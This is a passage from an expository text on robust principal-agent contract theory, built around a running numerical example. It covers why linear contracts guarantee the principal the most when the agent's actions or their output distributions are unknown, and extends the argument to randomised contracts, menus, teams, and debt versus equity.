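Without limited liability, the principal could sell the agent the project for 75, which is the most any contract can guarantee. The more the agent can lose, the closer the best contract gets to this sale. Suppose he can lose at most L, and accepts a contract only if the known actions let him expect a payoff of at least 0. If L is 25 or less, the principal keeps the half share and charges him L up front. If L is 50, she charges 50 and raises his share to 3/4, which guarantees her about 66.7. If L is 75, she charges 75 and gives him all the output.

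A linear contract is still optimal in Carroll's version with a participation constraint, which is the basis for the figures here. Suppose again that payments cannot be negative, but that the agent could earn 40 elsewhere. The half share leaves him 15 short of that. If the principal added a fixed payment of 15, her guarantee would fall to 10. If she instead raised his share to 0.65, her guarantee would be 21.5. Either change is enough to attract him, but the larger share also improves his incentives.

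The possible actions must also be varied enough. Carroll's result holds even if the principal fears only one extra action, provided it could be any action. But the argument fails if she considers only actions close to the known ones, because the worst case may then lie inside the region in Carroll's picture, where no supporting line exists. *Contracting with Unknown Technologies* finds that debt can be efficient in one extreme case and equity in another. Debt repays the investor first, while equity gives the investor a fixed share of profit. The argument for equity is strongest when the uncertainty is large.

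A manager may know that nobody produces 50 for free. Carroll also considers a version in which the principal knows a lower bound on the cost of any given mean output. If the bound is a convex function, a linear contract is still optimal. Suppose each unit of mean output beyond the first 10 costs the agent at least 0.1. The half share then guarantees 30 instead of 25, and the best share, about 0.48, guarantees only slightly more. If the bound depends on something other than the mean, the best contract can be nonlinear in output. For example, it can include a term in output squared if the principal knows that steady output costs more than erratic output with the same mean. The same reasoning covers bounds that depend on other observed variables.

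A contract can guarantee the principal something only if the agent cannot gain too much from actions that hurt her. The analysis so far has assumed that no action has a negative cost, which rules out private benefits such as theft. If an unknown action could bring the agent a benefit of up to B, the analysis is the same as if every cost were higher by B. With B = 11, the best share is √(36/100) = 0.6 and the guarantee falls to 16. Once B reaches 75, the whole surplus from working, no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll concludes that his model does not suit an agent who might be able to steal all the output.

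The principal's guarantee also depends on output never falling below 0. Suppose an unknown action could cause a loss of up to 21. A linear contract must then pay the agent a share of the sum of output and 21, so that no payment is negative. The best share is 5/11, and the guarantee falls from 25 to 15. If losses could exceed about 32, she would do better to pay the agent almost nothing and accept the 10 she gets from shirking.

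Finally, both parties are risk-neutral. Carroll reports that if they instead have known utility functions, the best contract makes the agent's utility, before effort costs, a linear function of the principal's, so the payment need not be linear in money. For example, if the principal is risk-neutral and the agent's utility is the square root of his pay, w, a contract of this kind could set √w equal to a tenth of what the principal keeps. It would pay him 25 when output is 75 and 100 when output is 200, raising his share from a third to a half.

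The theorem also compares only single contracts that the principal chooses without randomizing. Kambhampati and colleagues show that she can often raise her guarantee by choosing at random among linear contracts. Carroll shows that offering the agent a menu of contracts does not help.

### Beyond one principal and one agent

Many principals deal with an organisation instead of a single person. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, therefore start from the distributions of output that the principal thinks might follow each contract, and leave open who produces them. They show that a linear contract is best if these responses have two properties:

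- Richness: if a distribution might follow a contract, then so might any other distribution with the same mean output that pays the other side at least as much on average.
- Responsiveness: suppose a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for every distribution that might have followed the old one, and no more for some distribution that would not have. Then that distribution will not follow the new contract either.

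The proof starts with the worst outcome under a nonlinear contract. By richness, this is also the outcome at which the other side gets the largest fraction of output. The principal can replace the contract with a linear one that always pays this fraction. The new contract pays at least as much as the old one for higher output and can pay less for lower output. By responsiveness, output cannot fall below the old worst case.

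A hierarchy shows why the second property is needed. Suppose the principal pays a supervisor, who pays the agent. Linear contracts are optimal if the supervisor knows everything the agent can do, or if she may know more than the principal but fears that the agent has still other actions. They may not be optimal if she knows exactly what the principal knows and also maximises her worst case. The principal can then predict how she will pay the agent and gain by tailoring the contract to that prediction. Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse. If responsiveness fails for contracts that could plausibly be optimal, then for some values the principal could place on the outputs, a nonlinear contract beats every linear one.

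Teams raise a further problem because agents can gain at one another's expense. Dai and Toikka (2022) show in *Robust Incentives for Teams* that a contract that is robust to uncertainty about the game the agents play must align their interests. If the agents divide all the output among themselves, they must share it in fixed proportions. If an outside owner keeps what is left after the agents are paid, a linear contract gives the owner the best guarantee. Each agent bears the full cost of his effort but receives only part of what it yields, so the guarantee is positive only if the known technology is productive enough.

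Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, proves that robust contracts must generally link agents' pay, even when the agents produce independently. In symmetric cases with two outcomes, each agent earns more when the other does well. A principal who paid each agent only a share of his own output would therefore lose part of her guarantee.

In the reverse arrangement, which is common in investment, several principals share an agent. In *Robust contracts in common agency*, Marku, Ocampo and Tondji (2024) study a manager who runs projects for investors with conflicting interests. Each investor knows only some of the manager's actions and judges contracts by the worst case. In equilibrium, the investors' contracts are linear in total output.

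In franchising, the principal also does some of the work, such as advertising the brand. *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (Carroll and Bolte, 2023) drops limited liability and lets the principal decide whether to supply a costly input before the agent acts. She would like to sell him the project outright, but then she would have no reason to supply the input. The best contract therefore charges him a fixed fee and gives him the largest share that still makes supplying the input worthwhile for her. Suppose the input costs 13.75 in the running example. The agent's share can then be as high as 0.8, because the remaining 0.2 guarantees her just enough to cover that cost. Working leaves him 55 before the fee, so she can charge 55, which is also her guaranteed profit.

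If the principal can choose among several inputs, a nonlinear contract may do better, because it can make her worst case after a low input bad enough to commit her to a high one. Carroll and Bolte find that linear contracts are again optimal once there is enough uncertainty about the principal's behaviour as well as the agent's.

### Why linear contracts are common

Economists had explained linear contracts before, mostly with models in which the principal knows the probabilities. In Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 model, the agent adjusts his effort continuously while output fluctuates at random. The principal could make pay depend on the entire path of output, but under the best contract, pay is a linear function of the final total alone.

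Holmström and Milgrom present their linear-contract result as a form of robustness, since the agent has so many possible strategies. Carroll instead traces it to their assumption that a person's attitude to a gamble never depends on how much he has already gained or lost. Under that assumption, the best incentives from any moment onwards are the same whatever has happened before, so the rate of pay is constant and the contract is linear. Their result therefore depends on a particular form of risk aversion, whereas Carroll's depends on the principal not knowing all the actions available to the agent.

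Peter Diamond's 1998 model is closer to Carroll's. The agent chooses high or low effort, and can then pick any distribution of output with the corresponding mean at no extra cost. A linear contract is optimal, but so are many others, so the model does not explain why people would choose the linear one. Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro used a worst-case criterion in 1978, but they judged contracts by the ratio of the principal's profit to the largest possible surplus, and assumed quadratic effort costs. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, also derives linear contracts, but assumes the principal knows every action and its mean output, though not the full distribution.

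Employers may not literally maximise a worst case. Carroll thinks it is probably closer to the truth that people who cannot write down their problem exactly adopt a contract that does reasonably well across a range of rough models. A share of output does this with very little information, because the principal only needs to know one worthwhile thing the agent can do. By his theorem, no other form of contract gives a better guarantee. But Carroll presents no data on the shares people use, and his formula would be hard to test because it depends on the agent's cost of effort, which outsiders rarely observe.

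The theorem also does not justify the common shortcut in applied economics of assuming that the principal knows the technology and then considering only linear contracts. In the running example, that principal would pay the smallest share that makes the agent work, 25/90 or about 0.28, and expect to keep 72.2. If the agent had unknown actions, this share would guarantee the principal only 7.2.

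## What does the worst-case guarantee cost, and what can raise it?

In the running example, the half share guarantees the principal 25 whatever other actions the agent may have. If the agent can only work or shirk, however, the guarantee costs her 25 on average, because the half share leaves her 50 and the bonus of 100 at output 200 would leave her 75.

Only 2.8 of this loss comes from using a linear contract, since giving the agent a 0.28 share of output would leave the principal 72.2, which is 2.8 less than the bonus would. That share would also protect her from the surprise that ruined the bonus, a free one-in-a-hundred chance of producing 200. The agent would net 2.8 from working and less than 0.6 from taking that chance, so he would keep working. The principal gives up the other 22.2 by raising the share to one half, which stops free actions with a mean output between 10 and 50 from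 tempting the agent away from work.

She could choose less protection. A share of 0.4 would lower her guarantee by 2.5, to 22.5, but raise her payoff by 10, to 60, if there are no hidden actions. The maxmin rule gives no weight to that gain because it ranks contracts only by their guarantees.

In simple cases the premium is limited. Suppose the only known action, apart from doing nothing, has mean output m and cost c. The share with the best guarantee is √(c/m), which leaves the principal m − √(cm) if there are no other actions. No contract could leave her more than the surplus, m − c, which is larger by a factor of 1 + √(c/m). This factor is 1.5 in the running example and always below 2, so she keeps more than half of the surplus.

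### What linear contracts lose when everything is known

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) proved in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* that when the principal knows the whole technology and the agent has n actions, the best contract of any kind is worth at most n times as much as the best linear one.

To see why, suppose the agent's share rises gradually from 0 to 1 and he switches to action i, with mean output Rᵢ, at share αᵢ. He is indifferent at that point, so the principal receives all the extra surplus from the switch. Her payoff from the new action, (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ, is therefore at least as large as that extra surplus. The sum of these payoffs over every action he takes, including the first, is at least the surplus of the last action. This is the largest surplus available, because an agent who keeps all the output maximises surplus, and no contract can leave the principal more.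 The sum has at most n terms, so some linear contract brings her at least 1/n of that surplus. In the running example, the two terms are 10 and 72.2, and their sum exceeds the surplus of 75.

The bound is tight. Suppose three actions produce 1, 10 and 100 for certain, at costs of 0, 8.1 and 97.2. The principal can pay 97.2 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise, which leaves her 2.8. With a linear contract, she must pay a share of 0.9 to get 10 and 0.99 to get 100, so she keeps 1 either way, the same as if she paid nothing. With more actions and wider gaps between them, the ratio gets arbitrarily close to n.

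Dütting and colleagues also show that the loss factor grows at most with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest mean output, and at most with the logarithm of the same ratio for costs. Linear contracts therefore do very badly only if there are many actions and both outputs and costs vary enormously, and few of the popular models have all these features. If the number of actions and the variation in outputs and costs are all unlimited, the loss factor can be arbitrarily large even with three possible outputs. Allowing any contract whose payments never fall as output rises would not help much, since the best of these can still fall short by a factor of n − 1.

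A principal who has a prior but is unsure what type of agent she faces may lose less by using a linear contract. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) finds that linear contracts are close to optimal when this uncertainty is great enough.

### Drawing the contract at random

The half share is the best single contract, but the principal can guarantee more by choosing the contract at random. She draws a linear contract and shows it to the agent, who then chooses his action. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that some way of randomizing over linear contracts guarantees her more than any fixed contract whenever the best fixed contract pays a positive share.

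Suppose the principal tosses a coin to choose between shares of 0.5 and 0.4. The worst free action has a mean output of 50 against a share of 0.5 alone, and 37.5 against a share of 0.4 alone. If an opponent gave the agent both actions, the agent would choose the one that produces 50 even with a share of 0.4, because both are free and that one pays him more. The opponent would therefore gain nothing by adding the less productive action, and the principal would keep 25 or 30, which averages 27.5.

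The opponent could attach a cost to the more productive action, so that the agent avoids it when his share is low. But the action must then be even more productive for the agent to prefer it to work when his share is high, and the extra output helps the principal. Adding a cost is therefore useless to the opponent when the two shares are close together, though it can work when they are far apart. For example, a coin toss between shares of 0.5 and 0.1 guarantees only 19.5, because the opponent can add an action with a mean output of 60 and a cost of 5. The agent takes that action under the high share and shirks under the low one.

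Kambhampati extends the result to risk-averse agents, but it does require limited liability, since no draw can improve on selling the agent the project.

### The best distribution of shares

Kambhampati and colleagues then found the best random contract. They first showed that the principal can replace every contract she might draw with a linear one without lowering her guarantee, so she only has to choose a distribution of shares.

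Let U(α) be the agent's payoff under share α, and e(α) the mean output he then produces. If his share rises slightly, his payoff rises at the rate e(α), since he collects the increase on everything he produces. An unpaid agent cannot have a positive payoff, so U(0) ≤ 0, and for any highest share ᾱ

∫ e(α) dα from 0 to ᾱ = U(ᾱ) − U(0) ≥ S(ᾱ),

where S(ᾱ) is again what the agent can secure from the known actions. The principal keeps (1 − α)e(α) at share α. Suppose she draws shares between 0 and ᾱ with a density proportional to 1/(1 − α). The factor 1 − α then cancels, and her average payoff is a constant times the integral above. For the probabilities to add up to one, the constant must be 1/(−ln(1 − ᾱ)). Her guarantee is therefore at least

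S(ᾱ) / (−ln(1 − ᾱ)),

and she picks the ᾱ that makes this largest.

In the running example, S(ᾱ) is 100ᾱ − 25 once the share is high enough to make work worthwhile. The ratio is largest when ᾱ is about 0.62, where it equals 36.76/0.9613, or about 38.2. The principal draws a share between 0 and 0.62, with higher shares somewhat more likely and an average of about 0.36. The agent must see the drawn share before he acts, because otherwise he would respond only to the average, and a fixed share of 0.36 guarantees just 19.

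The draw protects the principal because an action that lowers output at some shares can raise it at others. Suppose the agent has a free action with a mean output of 50. At shares between 0.28 and 0.5 he takes it instead of working, so output falls from 100 to 50. At shares below 0.28 he takes it instead of shirking, so output rises from 10 to 50. With these probabilities the two effects cancel, and the principal still averages 38.2.

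No other draw guarantees more. To show this, Kambhampati and colleagues construct a technology against which every contract brings the principal at most 38.2. Call this amount v. In the running example, the agent can produce any mean output up to v for free, and any mean output e between v and 100 at a cost of

e − v − v ln(e/v).

Working, with a mean output of 100 and a cost of 25, is one of these actions. Once mean output e exceeds v, an extra unit costs the agent 1 − v/e. With a share α of up to 0.62, he therefore stops at e = v/(1 − α), and the principal keeps exactly v. A nonlinear contract cannot do better, because the agent can always scale back by sometimes producing nothing, which saves him 1 − v/e for each unit of mean output he gives up. To keep him at e, the contract must pay him at least that much per unit on average, which leaves the principal at most v.

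The draw raises her guarantee by about half in this example, and by a larger proportion when the known action has a higher cost. If the only known action had a mean output of 100 and a cost of 81, the best fixed contract would guarantee 1 and the best draw about 4.7. As the cost approaches 100, the ratio of the draw's guarantee to the fixed contract's grows without limit. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) likewise finds that the gain can be arbitrarily large with a single non-trivial known action.

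### Does the draw come before or after the danger?

If the agent can only work or shirk, randomising lowers the principal's average payoff from 50, under the half share, to 38.2. About a third of the time, she draws a share below 0.28 and he shirks. The known technology is therefore already one of the worst cases for the random contract.

The guarantee also depends on the agent's hidden actions being settled before the share is drawn. If an opponent could choose them after seeing the drawn share, the principal could count on only that share's own guarantee. None of these guarantees exceeds 25, and they average 17.5 under this draw, so the principal would do better to fix the share at one half.

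| Contract | Agent can only work or shirk | Guarantee if hidden actions precede the draw | Guarantee if they follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 100 at output 200 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of 0.28 | 72.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Share of 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Random share from 0 to 0.62 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 17.5 |

Decision theorists disagree about which timing a cautious person should assume. In his 1961 reply to Ellsberg, Raiffa suggested that people can protect themselves from ambiguity by randomising, as with the coin toss between betting on red and betting on black. Saito argues in a 2015 paper, cited by Kambhampati, that a person may reasonably believe randomising will not help her. There are axioms for both attitudes, and for people who are unsure about the timing.

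Kambhampati and colleagues favour the earlier timing when the uncertainty concerns a physical fact, such as which agent the principal has hired or what he can do. A lottery held just before she presents the contract should not change such facts. This seems right. Even an agent who looks for loopholes only after seeing his share fits the model, provided that what he could find, and at what cost, does not depend on the draw.

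The principal might still find it hard to keep to the share she draws. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that against the technology constructed above, she is indifferent among all the shares she might draw, so she has no reason to draw again. But this holds only if she keeps judging the shares against that technology. If she drew a share of 0.1 and reassessed it by its own worst case, she would find that it guarantees only 9 and would want to replace it with the half share.

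### Why menus add nothing

The principal could also offer a menu of contracts and let the agent, who knows his technology, pick one. Carroll showed that this does not raise her guarantee. Let w be the contract the agent would pick if he had only the known actions, and suppose he also has the free action that is worst for the principal under w. He takes that action. He may switch to another contract on the menu, but only if it pays him at least as much for the same distribution of output. Switching therefore leaves the principal no better off, and the menu guarantees her no more than w alone.

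Drawing a menu of contracts at random does not raise the guarantee either. Under the technology with the rising cost curve, every contract leaves the principal with at most 38.2, so no menu can do better.

Randomisation may not raise the guarantee when the principal is instead unsure what the agent believes about how output comes about. In *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, Rosenthal (2025) shows that, under broad conditions, a single affine contract then guarantees her as much as any randomisation over menus.

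### Ruling out the worst technologies

A principal who can rule out some technologies has less to guard against, and the best form of contract may change. In the main example in *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, the principal is an investor who judges contracts by their worst case, and the agent is an entrepreneur. Profit, scaled up here for readability, can be 0, 240 or 480. Effort e, between 0 and 1, costs the entrepreneur 240e² and yields 240 with probability 2e/3 and 480 with probability e²/3. The example looks for the contract that is best for the entrepreneur among those that guarantee the investor at least 10 on average.

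| Actions the investor considers possible | Best contract | Investor's payment at 240 | Investor's payment at 480 | Effort | Entrepreneur's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the known ones | Payment at middling profit only | 16 | 0 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Any that earn a profit at least one time in six | Debt of 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Any at all | Equity of 25 per cent | 60 | 120 | 0.5 | 30 |

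An investor who knows the technology should take nothing at the highest profit, because this gives the entrepreneur the strongest reason to work. But she would then get nothing if he had a free action that yields 480 one time in six and 0 otherwise. Debt solves this because it pays her 60 whenever there is a profit, which under that action averages the 10 she requires. It still leaves the entrepreneur everything above 60, so he works harder than he would under equity.

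Debt no longer guarantees the investor 10 if she cannot rely on a profit one time in six. The entrepreneur can secure 36 under the debt contract. A free action that yields 480 with probability 0.086 would also give him 36, because he keeps 420 each time it succeeds, but the investor would receive only about 5. Under equity her payment rises in proportion to his, so she still gets 10, but his incentives are weaker, and his effort and payoff both fall.

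Between these extremes, the best contract may be participating preferred equity, which repays the investor a fixed amount first and then gives her a share of the rest. *Contracting with Unknown Technologies* proves this only for particular technologies. The paper predicts equity finance in new industries, where investors have little experience, and debt in established ones such as restaurants. It also cites Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found participating preferred equity in about 40 per cent of the venture capital rounds in their data.

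### Learning from contracts already in use

Records of how agents behaved under earlier contracts can also shrink the uncertainty set. In *Robust Contracts*, Antic and Georgiadis (2022) assume that the principal knows what output agents produced under one or more contracts, but not what their actions cost them or what else they could have done. If she has seen only one contract, she can do no better than keep it.

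Suppose the principal has always paid the half share and agents have worked, but she does not know that work costs 25. If she cut the share, the agent might stop working, because work could cost him almost 50. If she raised it, he might do the same work for more pay. By keeping the half share, she can count on 50, twice what Carroll's principal can count on, even though that principal knows the cost of work. Her records are more useful than knowing that cost because they show what the agent does under this very contract. If he had a free action with a mean output of 51, for example, he would already be using it.

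Knowing a little about costs can make changing the contract worthwhile. If the principal were sure that work costs at most 4, she could cut the share to 0.2 and guarantee herself 64. In this example, changing the contract raises her guarantee only if she can be sure the cost is below about 8.6.

With records from two contracts, the principal may be able to construct a better one. *Data-Driven Contract Design* (Burkett and Rosenthal, 2024) gives an example with possible outputs of 0, 30 and 60.

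| Contract | Pay at 0, 30 and 60 | Observed probabilities of 0, 30 and 60 | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 4, 56 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 15 |
| B | 0, 20, 20 | 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 10 |

The principal would earn 25 if she could pay according to B and have agents behave as they do under A. Under A, the productive action pays the agent 16 more on average than the unproductive one, and he takes it, so its extra cost to him is at most 16. Under B, it pays only 15 more, and he does not take it, so its extra cost is at least 15. The extra pay under B therefore falls short of the extra cost by at most 1.

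The principal can close this gap with a small inducement. She pays the agent according to B plus a fifth of the profit that B leaves her, so he gets 0, 22 or 28. The productive action now pays him 18 more than the unproductive one, which certainly covers its extra cost. She earns 20 if he takes it and is guaranteed 16 even if he has actions that nobody has observed, which beats both existing contracts. The calculation mirrors Carroll's, with the profit of 25 in place of mean output and the gap of 1 in place of cost, so the guarantee is (√25 − √1)².

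Burkett and Rosenthal prove that whenever a new contract beats all the old ones, the best new contract is a mixture of old contracts plus a share of the remaining profit. Their results still hold if the agents in the data differ in ways the principal cannot see. But if all the old contracts were linear, the best choice is the most profitable of them. For example, suppose agents have worked under shares of 0.4 and 0.5. Under a share of 0.45, they might produce no more than under 0.4, so the principal could pay more for the same output.

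Antic and Georgiadis applied their method to a large experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, in which different groups did the same task under different incentives. Seven groups had purely financial incentives. Antic and Georgiadis treated each of the 127 possible selections of these seven schemes as the principal's data, and tried several values for a unit of output. In every case, the most profitable existing scheme had the best guarantee of any contract, existing or new. They suggest this may explain why firms are reluctant to experiment, and why similar firms may settle on quite different pay schemes.

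The result depends on the method assuming little about the agents. Burkett and Rosenthal contrast it with work by Georgiadis and Michael Powell, who assume that the agent's options vary smoothly. That assumption lets them use the same kind of data to identify small, profitable changes to an existing contract.

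## What if the actions are known but their results are not?

Suppose the principal knows every action the agent can take, what each costs him and how much it produces on average, but not how output varies around those averages. A share of output again gives her the best guarantee, which is much higher than when the agent might have actions she doesn't know about. In the running example, a share of about 0.28 leaves her 72.2 on average however output varies, whereas 25 was the most any single contract could guarantee if the agent might have other actions.

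A firm could be in this position if it has enough records to estimate average sales at each level of effort but not how often sales are very high or very low. Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Contracting under Distributional Uncertainty*, give salesforce pay as an example. Li and Liang (2025), in *Robustly Optimal Contracts for Agricultural Supply Chains*, study farmers and landowners who face uncertain yields and rely on statistics such as the mean and variance.

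### When the principal knows only the averages

Dütting and colleagues proved in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* that some linear contract gives the best guarantee when the principal knows only costs and mean outputs. Zuo gives a shorter argument. Take any contract w and draw a straight line through its payments at the lowest and highest outputs, here 0 and 200. The line is also a contract, which pays

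w(0) + [w(200) − w(0)] × y/200.

The principal cannot rule out that every action yields either 0 or 200, with work yielding 200 half the time and shirking one time in twenty. In that case, w and the line pay the same at every output that can occur, so the agent makes the same choice under both and the principal earns the same. The contract w cannot guarantee her more than she earns in this case. The line earns her that amount in every case, because its average payment depends only on mean output, so it guarantees at least as much as w.

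The principal can then drop the fixed sum w(0), as in the proof of Carroll's theorem. If the line slopes downwards, it rewards the agent for producing less, so she is better off paying nothing.

The best share is then the smallest that gets the agent to work, about 0.28.

| Contract | Principal knows the distributions | She knows only the means | The agent may have unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|
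| Bonus of 100 at output 200 | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 for any positive output | 70 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Share of 0.28 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 7.2 |
| Share of 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The bonus fails because work might yield exactly 100 every time. The agent would then never earn the bonus by working, so he would shirk. If shirking yields 200 one time in twenty, the agent produces 10 on average, and the principal pays him an average of 5.

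If the agent could choose the distribution himself, as in Diamond's 1998 model, he would instead respond to the same bonus by working and producing 200 half the time and 0 otherwise. He and the principal would each receive 50 on average. Li and Wang use a similar example to distinguish the two models. An agent who chooses the distribution for his own benefit may also benefit the principal, which the worst-case distribution by definition does not.

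### Why the guarantee is 72.2 instead of 25

When the agent may have actions the principal does not know about, she raises his share to one half so that free but less productive actions do not tempt him away from work. If she knows every action and its mean result, she can rule such actions out and pays only enough to make work as attractive as shirking.

Li and Wang note that choosing the contract at random does not help when only the results of actions are unknown, although it raises the principal's guarantee when the actions themselves are unknown. If every action yields either 0 or 200, no contract brings the principal more than 72.2, so choosing among contracts at random cannot average more than that.

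The higher guarantee requires precise knowledge of means and costs. If work cost 26 instead of 25, or produced 99 on average instead of 100, an agent with a share of 0.28 would shirk and the principal would keep 7.2. She can allow for such errors by offering a larger share. A share of 0.35 leaves her 65 and keeps the agent working as long as the cost is at most 31.5. The half share leaves her 50 and keeps the agent working at a cost of up to 45.

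Learning the distributions would gain the principal only 2.8 here, the amount she loses by using a linear contract when she knows everything. Zuo compares the best linear contract with the largest possible surplus in a smooth case, where the principal's benefit grows with effort to the power k and the agent's cost with effort to the power h. The principal then keeps a fraction h^(−k/(h − k)) of the surplus, which is about 79 per cent if the benefit grows with the square root of effort and the cost with its square.

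### What further information is worth

Learning part of the truth may not help the principal. Suppose she finds out that shirking yields 100 one time in ten and never yields 200, as in the original example. Work might still yield 100 every time. She would then have to pay the agent 27.8 at output 100 to get him to work, which again leaves her 72.2.

Suppose instead that she knows the distribution for work but not for shirking. Shirking might yield 100 one time in twenty and 200 one time in forty. Each output would then be ten times as likely under work as under shirking, so both would be equally good evidence of effort. Work would cost her 27.8 on average however she divided the payments between them. She can safely use the bonus only if she knows enough about both actions.

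Li and Wang prove a general version of this for affine contracts, which pay a share of output plus a fixed sum. They assume that the agent's cost rises ever faster as mean output rises. An affine contract then stays optimal as long as the principal cannot rule out a distribution of the kind just described, in which a more productive action raises the probability of every output above the lowest in the same proportion. This covers a principal who knows that every action can produce every output, as well as their examples in which she knows an upper limit on the variance or has some information about how likely the highest output is. In the running example, no upper limit on the variances would help her. If work always yields 100 and shirking yields 100 one time in ten, the results vary as little as these means allow, and she can already get no more than 72.2.

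If the principal knows the variances exactly, as well as the means, and there are only three possible outputs, she can work out all three probabilities. She is then back in the textbook model and can use the bonus. With more outputs she remains uncertain about the probabilities, but she can add a term in output squared to the contract. The average payment then depends only on the mean and variance, so the remaining uncertainty does not affect it, just as uncertainty does not affect the average payment under a share when she knows only the means. In Li and Wang's example with four outputs, a contract with a squared term guarantees 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the best affine contract.

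### Several signals

The straight-line argument relies on joining the lowest and highest outputs. If pay depends on several signals at once, there are no two such end points. Zuo's main proof covers this case, assuming that every task produces a signal whose mean the principal knows and that effort becomes steadily more costly.

Suppose a salesperson sells two products. His efforts, a₁ and a₂, are each between 0 and 1 and equal his chances of selling the first and second product. This effort costs him 5(a₁² + a₂²). The principal does not know how the two sales are related. She considers a bonus of 8 if he sells both.

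The first step is to find the highest average payment that each level of effort could bring. These payments form the concave envelope of the contract, which is the lowest concave surface that lies on or above it. The salesperson cannot sell both products more often than he sells the less likely one, so the envelope is 8 × min(a₁, a₂).

The next step is to find the effort at which the envelope exceeds the cost by the most, which is 0.4 on each product. At that point, a flat surface touches the envelope from above and rises with each effort at the same rate as that effort's cost, here 4. This surface is itself a contract, a commission of 4 per sale. Zuo calls the effort "self-inducing" because the agent would choose it under that contract.

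Suppose that an effort of 0.4 on each product leads to two sales 40 per cent of the time and none otherwise. The bonus and the commission then pay the same for this effort. For any other effort, the bonus pays no more than the commission, because the flat surface is never below the bonus. The salesperson therefore chooses 0.4 under either contract, and the principal earns the same from both. The commission earns her that amount however the sales are related, so its guarantee is at least as good as the bonus's.

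The commission is much better than the bonus. If each sale is worth 10 to her, the commission of 4 per sale guarantees her 4.8, and the best commission, 5 per sale, guarantees her 5. The bonus guarantees her nothing, because the two sales might coincide so rarely that he makes no effort.

### Several principals and teams

The same method works when several principals contract with one agent. For any set of contracts, Zuo finds affine contracts that give every principal at least as good a guarantee. The proof applies the envelope to the sum of the contracts. With d signals, the critical distribution needs at most d + 1 outcomes. An affine contract has d + 1 coefficients, so each principal can match her old payments at all of those outcomes.

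This does not establish that the principals would choose such contracts. Zuo adds assumptions about costs and benefits to find an equilibrium in linear contracts. The agent's effort in this equilibrium is inefficiently low because each principal relies on the incentives the others provide. If costs are quadratic and the principals' benefits are proportional to effort, the agent exerts 1/(n + 1) of the efficient effort when there are n principals, which is half with one principal and a fifth with four.

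The known-means result also extends to combinations of actions or agents. *Combinatorial Contracts* (2021) proves it for an agent who can take any set of actions at once, and *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) proves it for a principal who knows the mean output of every set of agents that might work.

Zuo's result for teams is more negative. Here too, the team members know only the mean output of each combination of efforts, and Zuo looks for efforts that would be an equilibrium under every distribution with those means. Suppose output is zero whenever one member does nothing. If any member's contract is not affine, the only such equilibrium is one in which nobody works. This is because the same mean output can give different average payments under a curved contract, depending on the distribution. Under some distribution, a member could therefore work slightly less for the same average pay, and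 would. Requiring an equilibrium under every distribution is demanding, since a team that knew the true distribution might well work under a curved contract.

### Estimates with a margin of error

A firm may have estimates of the whole distribution and some idea of their accuracy, rather than knowing only the means. In *Robust Contract Designs*, Yu and Kong (2020) assume that the parameters of the output distribution lie in an ellipsoid, the usual shape of a confidence region for several estimates. The firm judges a contract by its worst case over the ellipsoid, and the agent must be willing to take the intended action for all parameter values in it.

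*Robust Contract Designs* finds that if the agent is risk-neutral, the best contract is a base payment plus a fixed share of output, and no other type of contract is robust in the paper's sense. For a more general form of uncertainty about the distribution of output, it derives a "generalised linear contract".

A risk-averse agent gets a different contract. Yu and Kong assume that his utility consists of straight segments, so that the value of an extra unit of pay drops at certain points. The only optimal contract then also consists of straight segments, with progressive fixed payments and commission rates. The rising commission rates offset the falling value of pay. Suppose he values each unit of pay beyond 30 half as much as the units before it. If he gets 0.3 of output up to 100 and 0.6 of anything above, every unit of output is worth the same to him. Yu and Kong connect this with the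 quotas common in sales plans, where the commission changes once sales reach a target.

Small errors in the probabilities are not enough to make a linear contract best. Suppose each probability in the running example could be off by up to 0.001. A bonus of 101 at output 200 would still get the agent to work and would guarantee the principal more than 74, while no share of output could guarantee more than 72.2. Yu and Kong's result must therefore also depend on how their parameters enter the distribution.

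### When both sides are unsure

In the models so far, except the team model, the agent knows what his actions produce. In *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, Dumav and Khan (2019) assume that both parties know the available actions but attach a set of possible output distributions to each action. The agent may know more than the principal, in which case his sets lie inside hers. Each party judges a contract by the worst case within that party's own sets. Dumav and Khan argue that nonlinear contracts do badly because they make the two parties' worst cases diverge.

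Suppose work yields 0 a quarter of the time, 200 with a probability between 1/8 and 3/8, and 100 otherwise. Shirking yields 100 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and 0 otherwise. Both parties know only this.

If the principal pays only when output is 200, the agent fears that 200 is rare. She must offer him 200 to make him work, which leaves her nothing at that output. Her worst case is therefore that 200 is common, and the contract guarantees her only 37.5. If she instead pays him a share of output, both fear a low mean output. A share of 0.32 is enough to make him work, and it guarantees her 59.3.

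Dumav and Khan conclude that linear contracts do as well as any others under very general conditions. The main condition is that each action has more than one possible distribution. This conclusion seems too broad. In the example, the principal could instead take 80.8 of any positive output and leave the agent the rest. He would get 19.2 at output 100 and 119.2 at output 200, and these payments are just enough to make him work in his worst case. She would collect 80.8 three times in four, whichever distribution is true, so her guarantee would be 60.6.

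This contract is debt, and it also avoids a conflict between the parties' worst cases, since the principal is fully protected from the uncertainty that worries the agent. Avoiding that conflict is therefore not enough to single out a linear contract. The known-means result is better supported because its uncertainty set is large enough to include the distributions that rule out every nonlinear contract.

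### Debt and equity

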